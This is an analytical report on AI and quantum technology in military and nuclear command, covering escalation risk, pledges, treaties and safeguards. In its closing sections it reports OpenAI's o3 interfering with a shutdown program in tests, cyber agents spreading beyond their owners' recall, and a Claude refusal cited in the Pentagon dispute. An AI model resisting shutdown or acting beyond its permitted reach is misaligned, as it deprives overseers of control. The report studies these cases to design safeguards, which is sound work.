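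SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insights 2026* collects more alarming predictions, many of them from companies that sell security products. Ross Coffman, a retired American general who heads the company Forward Edge-AI, warned that a "quantum-accelerated network" attacking a country could escalate without human authorisation. Carlos Moreira, who heads the chip company SEALSQ, predicted that quantum processors and AI would converge by 2026 and work together faster than people could understand. No public evidence from 2026 supports this. John Bruggeman of the technology company CBTS replied that quantum computers suit only certain tasks, which is consistent with the UNIDIR primer. Coffman's worry about automated escalation is reasonable, but it applies even without quantum hardware.

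If someone did build the whole chain, people could lose control of it because it acted too fast for them to intervene or because they didn't understand what it was doing. A person who approved each attack and could check the target with ordinary sensors would interrupt the chain.

### Could investigators reconstruct a quantum decision?

The primer also warns that people may be unable to reconstruct how a quantum AI system reached its output. Investigators can often rerun an ordinary AI program with the same data and settings. But measuring a quantum state destroys most of the information in it, so the computation behind a decision to attack could be "irretrievable".

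A quantum computer cannot copy the states in the middle of a computation into a log as it runs. But a quantum program is an ordinary list of instructions, so investigators can run it again if its operators save the instructions, the input data, the machine's settings and the final output.

Suppose a quantum program labels a vehicle hostile in 70% of runs. Investigators could estimate that figure to within about three percentage points by repeating the program 1,000 times, and then ask why anyone had used such an uncertain label to approve an attack. But they could not explain why a particular run produced "hostile" rather than "not hostile", because that result is random in standard quantum theory.

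Investigators could also simulate a small quantum program. Storing the full state of 30 qubits takes about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. For 50 qubits it takes about 18 million gigabytes, so this method would fail for the large programs that give a quantum computer its advantage. Some answers are easy to check without knowing how the machine found them. For example, anyone can measure the length of a route that a quantum computer proposes for a drone.

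The warning that a computation cannot be retrieved is strongest for a system that receives quantum states directly from quantum sensors. Its operators could not keep a copy of that input, so nobody could repeat the computation on the same data. The primer treats such systems as a long-term vision. Near-term systems will mostly process ordinary data, which operators can save, so the warning is overstated for them. Investigators may still find it hard to explain the output, but the same is true of ordinary neural networks.

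### Why the odds do not simply multiply

Each scenario needs several unlikely things to happen together. Suppose, for illustration, that a scenario has four conditions and each has a 30% chance of holding. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

The result changes if the conditions have a common cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a severe crisis, which would raise the chance of each condition to 70%. Without a crisis, each has a chance of about 13%, so its overall chance is still 30%. The chance that all four hold is now:

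0.3 × 0.7⁴ + 0.7 × 0.13⁴ ≈ 7%

That is about nine times the earlier figure, although no single condition has become more likely overall. Nearly all the risk comes from the crisis. The chance that all four conditions hold is 24% if the crisis happens and about 0.03% if it doesn't.

In a real crisis, leaders might put automated forces on alert just as spies intruded more often and tired staff checked less. A sudden advance in AI could also raise several risks at once, since it might produce better cyber agents and new attacks on encryption while pushing armed forces to automate faster.

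Some connections reduce the danger. Warnings about codebreaking encourage governments to replace their encryption, and commanders who distrust their data may switch their weapons to manual control. If the crisis in the same invented example lowers the chance of one condition to 10% instead of raising it to 70%, the joint chance falls from about 7% to about 1%. A safeguard that works in a crisis therefore reduces the risk much more than one that works only in peacetime.

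### Are such accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next, with little time to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water to a reactor that was already losing it.

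The sensors, assessment centres and response systems in nuclear command are tightly coupled, according to the political scientist Stephen Cimbala, who is quoted in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* reports that digital technology has also made nuclear command systems much more complex.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. These "high-reliability organisations" train constantly, keep backups and learn from small mistakes. They also let junior staff act when they see danger, so even a low-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing.

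The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the American nuclear record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the record to support the optimists but found a long list of near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

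Safety measures can also create new dangers. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. The bomber was there partly to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders who lost contact with the radar could tell an attack from a broken link. If it had hit the base, they might have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at once, which would have looked like an attack.

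Backups help much less when they share a weakness. If two warning systems each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 cases. If half of each system's failures come from a fault in software they share, they fail together about once in 200 cases. Two data links that rely on the same broken signature method would have this problem.

Perrow's theory is hard to disprove because his supporters can count both accidents and near-accidents as evidence, and because it does not predict how often accidents will happen. Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon by accident in more than 80 years. Sagan's cases show that safeguards fail, but something still prevented a disaster each time.

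The high-reliability approach suits work that people can practise. The US Navy trained its Aegis crews to stay closely involved with their automated defences, and AISI tightened its controls after its own agents misbehaved. Organisations can also learn the wrong lesson when nothing terrible happens. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the idea, from research on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, that people who repeatedly break a safety rule without harm come to see breaking it as normal. OpenAI's staff may have made a similar mistake when they let a test continue after the alert of 27 June 2026, though a single decision is not enough to establish a pattern.

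Perrow's theory fits two hostile automated forces better because they cannot rehearse a crisis together, each tries to mislead the other, and their crews may have no time to use their skill. His theory implies that more training would not be enough, so governments should also loosen the coupling between systems by building in delays and keeping nuclear networks separate from others.

### Which scenario is most dangerous

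The ranking below is based on how likely each scenario is over the next ten years and how much damage it could do. It is a judgement, because no one has the data to calculate the odds.

| Rank | Scenario | Likelihood | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaders pre-delegate to machines or lower commanders | Low in peacetime, much higher in a severe crisis | Accidental nuclear war |
| 2 | Forged data enters an automated force | Moderate for a small incident, low for a war | Conventional war that turns nuclear |
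| 3 | A cyber agent spreads beyond recall | Moderate for days of disruption, low for lasting spread | Widespread damage, or an accident that a rival takes for an attack |
| 4 | A codebreaking method leaks | Unknown | Stolen secrets and forged identities on many networks |
| 5 | A quantum chain runs from detection to attack | Very low | Hasty attacks that nobody can explain |

Pre-delegation ranks first because it needs no new technology and could lead directly to nuclear use. It could happen even if no code has been broken, as long as leaders believe one has. The best argument for ranking it lower is that leaders in a real crisis may be more careful than players in a wargame.

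Forged data could cause harm sooner because attackers can use stolen passwords. This scenario ranks second because most attacks still need a person's approval, and because nuclear orders rely mainly on secret codes that an attacker could not forge by breaking public-key cryptography. It would rank first if governments let automated systems attack an enemy's territory without a person's approval.

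A runaway agent ranks third because test agents have already shown the first part of the problem, but defenders can still rebuild their networks, as they did after NotPetya. Evidence that a military agent had survived for months on hijacked machines would be a reason to rank it higher.

A leaked codebreaking method ranks fourth because losing secrets is different from losing control of a crisis. A leak would endanger human control mainly by helping someone forge data or by frightening leaders into pre-delegation. Since it could cause either of the two most dangerous scenarios, preventing it is more urgent than its rank suggests. Some people would rank it first, because American agencies have confirmed that AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use.

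The quantum chain comes last because quantum decryption, its central part, does not yet work well enough to matter. A chain of sensors, AI and weapons could create most of the same danger much sooner without it.

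## Rules, agreements and safeguards that keep people in charge

Governments can reduce most of these dangers before a crisis starts. So far they have agreed mainly that people must decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. That promise requires little of them, and rivals cannot verify it. Some older safeguards inside nuclear command systems have a stronger record because they have worked in real emergencies.

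### Promises about nuclear launch

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is not binding and addresses only launches decided by a machine. It does not rule out giving a lower-ranking commander advance authority to launch, because a human would still make the decision.

France, Britain and the United States had gone further in 2022, as Shanahan notes, promising in a UN working paper to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. "Informing" could cover early warning and intelligence analysis, although the paper does not mention AI. A draft of the State Department's later declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the final version does not refer to nuclear weapons.

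In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The statement carries no penalty and does not limit the use of AI in warning or advice.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

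The vote does not show that these governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States opposed a demand that resembles their own 2022 promise. Washington objects partly to the forum, and PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reported that in October 2026 it argued the UN was the wrong place to discuss military AI. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* reported that India told the same UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

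Trump and Xi apparently agreed on human control of more than nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent did not define "major", and an officer who approves a target after looking at it for 20 seconds would still count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

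| Commitment | Who accepted it | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Political promise |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 states, none of them a nuclear-weapon state | Entire nuclear command systems | Not binding |
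| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | China, United States, by Bessent's account | "Major" military operations | Unwritten |

### What a launch pledge leaves uncovered

A president could keep the 2024 pledge and still order a launch because an AI model had classified a false alarm as an attack. Shanahan also warns that an enemy could use AI to fake audio or video of political and military leaders during a crisis. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear options. A president who knew that a paragraph came from a model could ask whether anyone had read the original reports. Governments could adopt this rule without a treaty, but officials could still miss a summary that an analyst had copied from a model without saying so.

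No state can easily verify another's pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit missile bases and count warheads. Software is much harder to inspect. The only difference between a program that recommends a launch and one that carries it out may be a single setting, which its owner could change after the inspectors left. Nuclear states are also unlikely to show their command software to a rival.

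A pledge that nobody can verify may still have some value. Shanahan points out that the mere belief that a rival is automating its nuclear decisions could be destabilising, so a credible denial might help. The pledge also gives officers and officials a reason to refuse a design that breaks it.

Taking missiles off high alert would do more to slow down a launch. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that warns of the dangers of hair-trigger alert. If crews needed hours to prepare a missile, a false alarm could not lead to its launch within minutes. If the warheads were stored apart from the missiles, a rival could see some of the preparations by satellite. Opponents reply that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert, and that weapons in storage are easier to destroy. Submarines at sea avoid much of that problem because their crews can wait.

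### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, then let the weapon find targets itself.

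Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions and design them to operate within the commander's limits on time and place. If a weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or request further instructions from its operator. This requirement makes a runaway exchange less likely, although one side can still escalate a lot within its limits.

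The directive exempts some defences that people supervise, such as those that protect ships from sudden missile attacks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, so it would not apply to a military AI agent that attacks networks. It also does not cover software that only recommends targets, such as Maven.

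The directive is a Pentagon policy, so a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. The rule is public, but the reviews are largely secret, so outsiders cannot check them. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgment in military AI, but Congress had not passed either by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

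### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and any one of the treaty's 128 parties can block a decision.

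The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The campaigner Beatrice Fihn said countries were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026).

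Support is wider in the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In November 2025, 156 states voted in committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with 5 against and 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In October 2026 the number in favour rose to 163. These states could write their own treaty, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

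The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would address people's failure to understand the systems they use, and limits on where and how long other weapons may operate would give people more chances to intervene. Neither measure would cover Lavender, the Israeli system that marked suspected militants, because officers formally approved the strikes.

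### Whether binding limits would help

Armed forces have practical reasons to oppose binding limits. A ship facing dozens of missiles may not survive if its crew has to approve each shot. In Ukraine, jamming can stop a pilot from guiding a drone all the way to its target. A rival could show inspectors a weapon that needs human approval, then remove the requirement in wartime with a software update. Supporters of autonomy add that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, and that accurate machines might kill fewer civilians than tired soldiers do.

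States may also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began withdrawing from the landmine ban because they feared a Russian attack.

Supporters of a treaty can answer some of these objections by narrowing it. A narrower treaty could allow automatic defences against incoming missiles but require a person's approval for attacks on enemy territory. The law could also set a standard for how well a commander must understand a weapon before using it. Parties to the same convention set a precedent in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before armies depended on them. But those armies gave up much less than they would by giving up autonomous drones.

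The objection about cheating is harder to answer, because a country that honoured the limits might lose a battle to one that did not. But keeping people in charge of its own counterattacks would still protect it from some of its own mistakes. This makes a narrow treaty more realistic than a general ban, though neither is close to being agreed.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also limit what an armed force does with AI. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company argued that today's best models are not reliable enough for such weapons. No American law bans fully autonomous weapons, so excluding them would have gone further than the law does.

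On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Four days later Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of military contracts. A California court ruled against one designation in August and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

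The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The appeals court found this concern reasonable, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The court cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Those who think elected governments should set military rules can also argue that companies are not accountable to voters.

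Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider its Anthropic ruling. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that AI companies would stop adding safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for any it disliked. Commanders can also plan around a limit written into a contract because they know about it beforehand, which they can't do with an unexpected refusal.

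Whatever the courts decide, a company's terms are a weak way to keep people in charge. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other companies in its classified systems, so it could replace a supplier whose terms it rejected. A company may also be unable to see how soldiers use its model on a secret network. Anthropic's exclusion might have prevented one unreliable model from controlling weapons, but it could not have set a rule for every model.

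### Hotlines and the new AI incident channel

A government whose weapon or software has gone wrong can try to explain this to its rival. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Americans needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, so the two governments set up a direct line the next year. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the 1967 Middle East war, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending were only going to help the ship.

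A hotline works only if one side sends a message and the other accepts it. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and did not publicly admit the mistake until two days later. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. The missile killed nobody, and Pakistan did not fire back.

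In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text placed it in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 11 November *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the channel. Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have confirmed that the promised exchange took place or that the channel is working.

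The channel could help when one country's AI agent strayed into the other's networks. To be useful, a warning would have to identify the intruding software so that the other side could find and remove it, not just deny responsibility. But those details may also reveal how the agent breaks in, so a military would hesitate to share them.

Such a warning also depends on the owner knowing what its agent has done, and OpenAI took nine days to find out in the Hugging Face attack. Even if the owner knew at once, officials might need 15 minutes to draft, translate and read a message. In that time, a missile from a nearby submarine could land, and automated forces that respond to each other every 10 seconds could do so 90 times. A hotline is therefore most useful before both sides switch their forces to automatic control, or during a pause built into their systems.

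### Delays built into automated forces

A state can build a pause into its own forces without waiting for a treaty. The model is the trading halt, which regulators extended after the flash crash of 2010. American exchanges now stop all trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day, and for another 15 if it falls 13%. They used this rule four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

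The military version could limit the number of automatic replies instead of the time. In the simple model of a flash war, each reply is 20% stronger than the last and one comes every 10 seconds, so the force grows to about 56,000 times its starting level in 10 minutes. If the systems have to stop and ask a person after five replies, it grows to only about 2.5 times that level, however fast the machines are. One side can impose this limit alone, because an enemy system that only reacts would then have nothing new to answer. But that side has to accept the last attack without an immediate reply.

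A forced pause can backfire. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced automatic trading halts, and regulators suspended the system within a week. Many analysts thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt stopped trading. In war, a commander who expected a forced pause might likewise fire more weapons before it began. An enemy who knew about the pause could also attack during it, so missile defences should keep working while the counterattack is paused.

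Armed forces already adjust how freely their air defences may fire. Under "weapons hold", for example, American crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. But nobody has publicly tested a limit on how two opposing automated forces may respond to each other.

### Confirmation, sensors and backup communications

The US Air Force used a form of positive human confirmation for its nuclear bombers from the late 1950s. If commanders feared an attack, they could send the bombers towards the Soviet Union. The crews had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue, so a radio failure would have stopped the attack. A dead hand system has the opposite default, because losing contact with leaders helps to set it off.

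Human confirmation counters automation bias only if the person examines evidence that the machine has not already interpreted. Some airport X-ray machines occasionally insert images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage to test whether screeners notice. An armed force could similarly test its reviewers by adding known errors to practice target lists. If reviewers approved half of those errors, commanders would know that human approval was not catching enough mistakes.

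Independent sensors have helped officers identify false warnings of attack. In November 1979, a training program mistakenly fed a simulated Soviet attack into the American warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and recognised the false alarm within minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings, and the sensors again showed no attack.

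This safeguard takes time, because radars detect a missile later than satellites do. A government that requires detection by both may have several minutes less to decide. The delay is worth accepting if its forces can survive an attack.

Some of the backup communications that would make pre-delegation less tempting already exist. The US Navy's E-6B aircraft can send orders to submarines by very low-frequency radio, without using the public telephone network or the internet. The Air Force has launched unarmed missiles in tests by sending commands from these aircraft. In October 2010, a fault cut normal contact between an underground control network and 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about an hour, but officials said the aircraft could still have controlled them. The tests and this incident show that the equipment works, but not that it would survive a nuclear war.

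### Stopping a cyber agent

A cyber agent that stops unless its owner keeps renewing a password follows the same rule as the bombers. The owner could also limit its network access, computing power and operating time, again from outside the agent. In 2025 tests by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The model is old by late-2026 standards, but the result is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone.

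OpenAI could shut down its agents in July 2026 because they ran on its own computers. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the same control over an agent copied onto machines in an enemy's network. An armed force could make such an agent depend on regular permission to keep working, but the enemy could then disable it by cutting its connection to its owner. Without that requirement, the owner may be unable to stop the agent.
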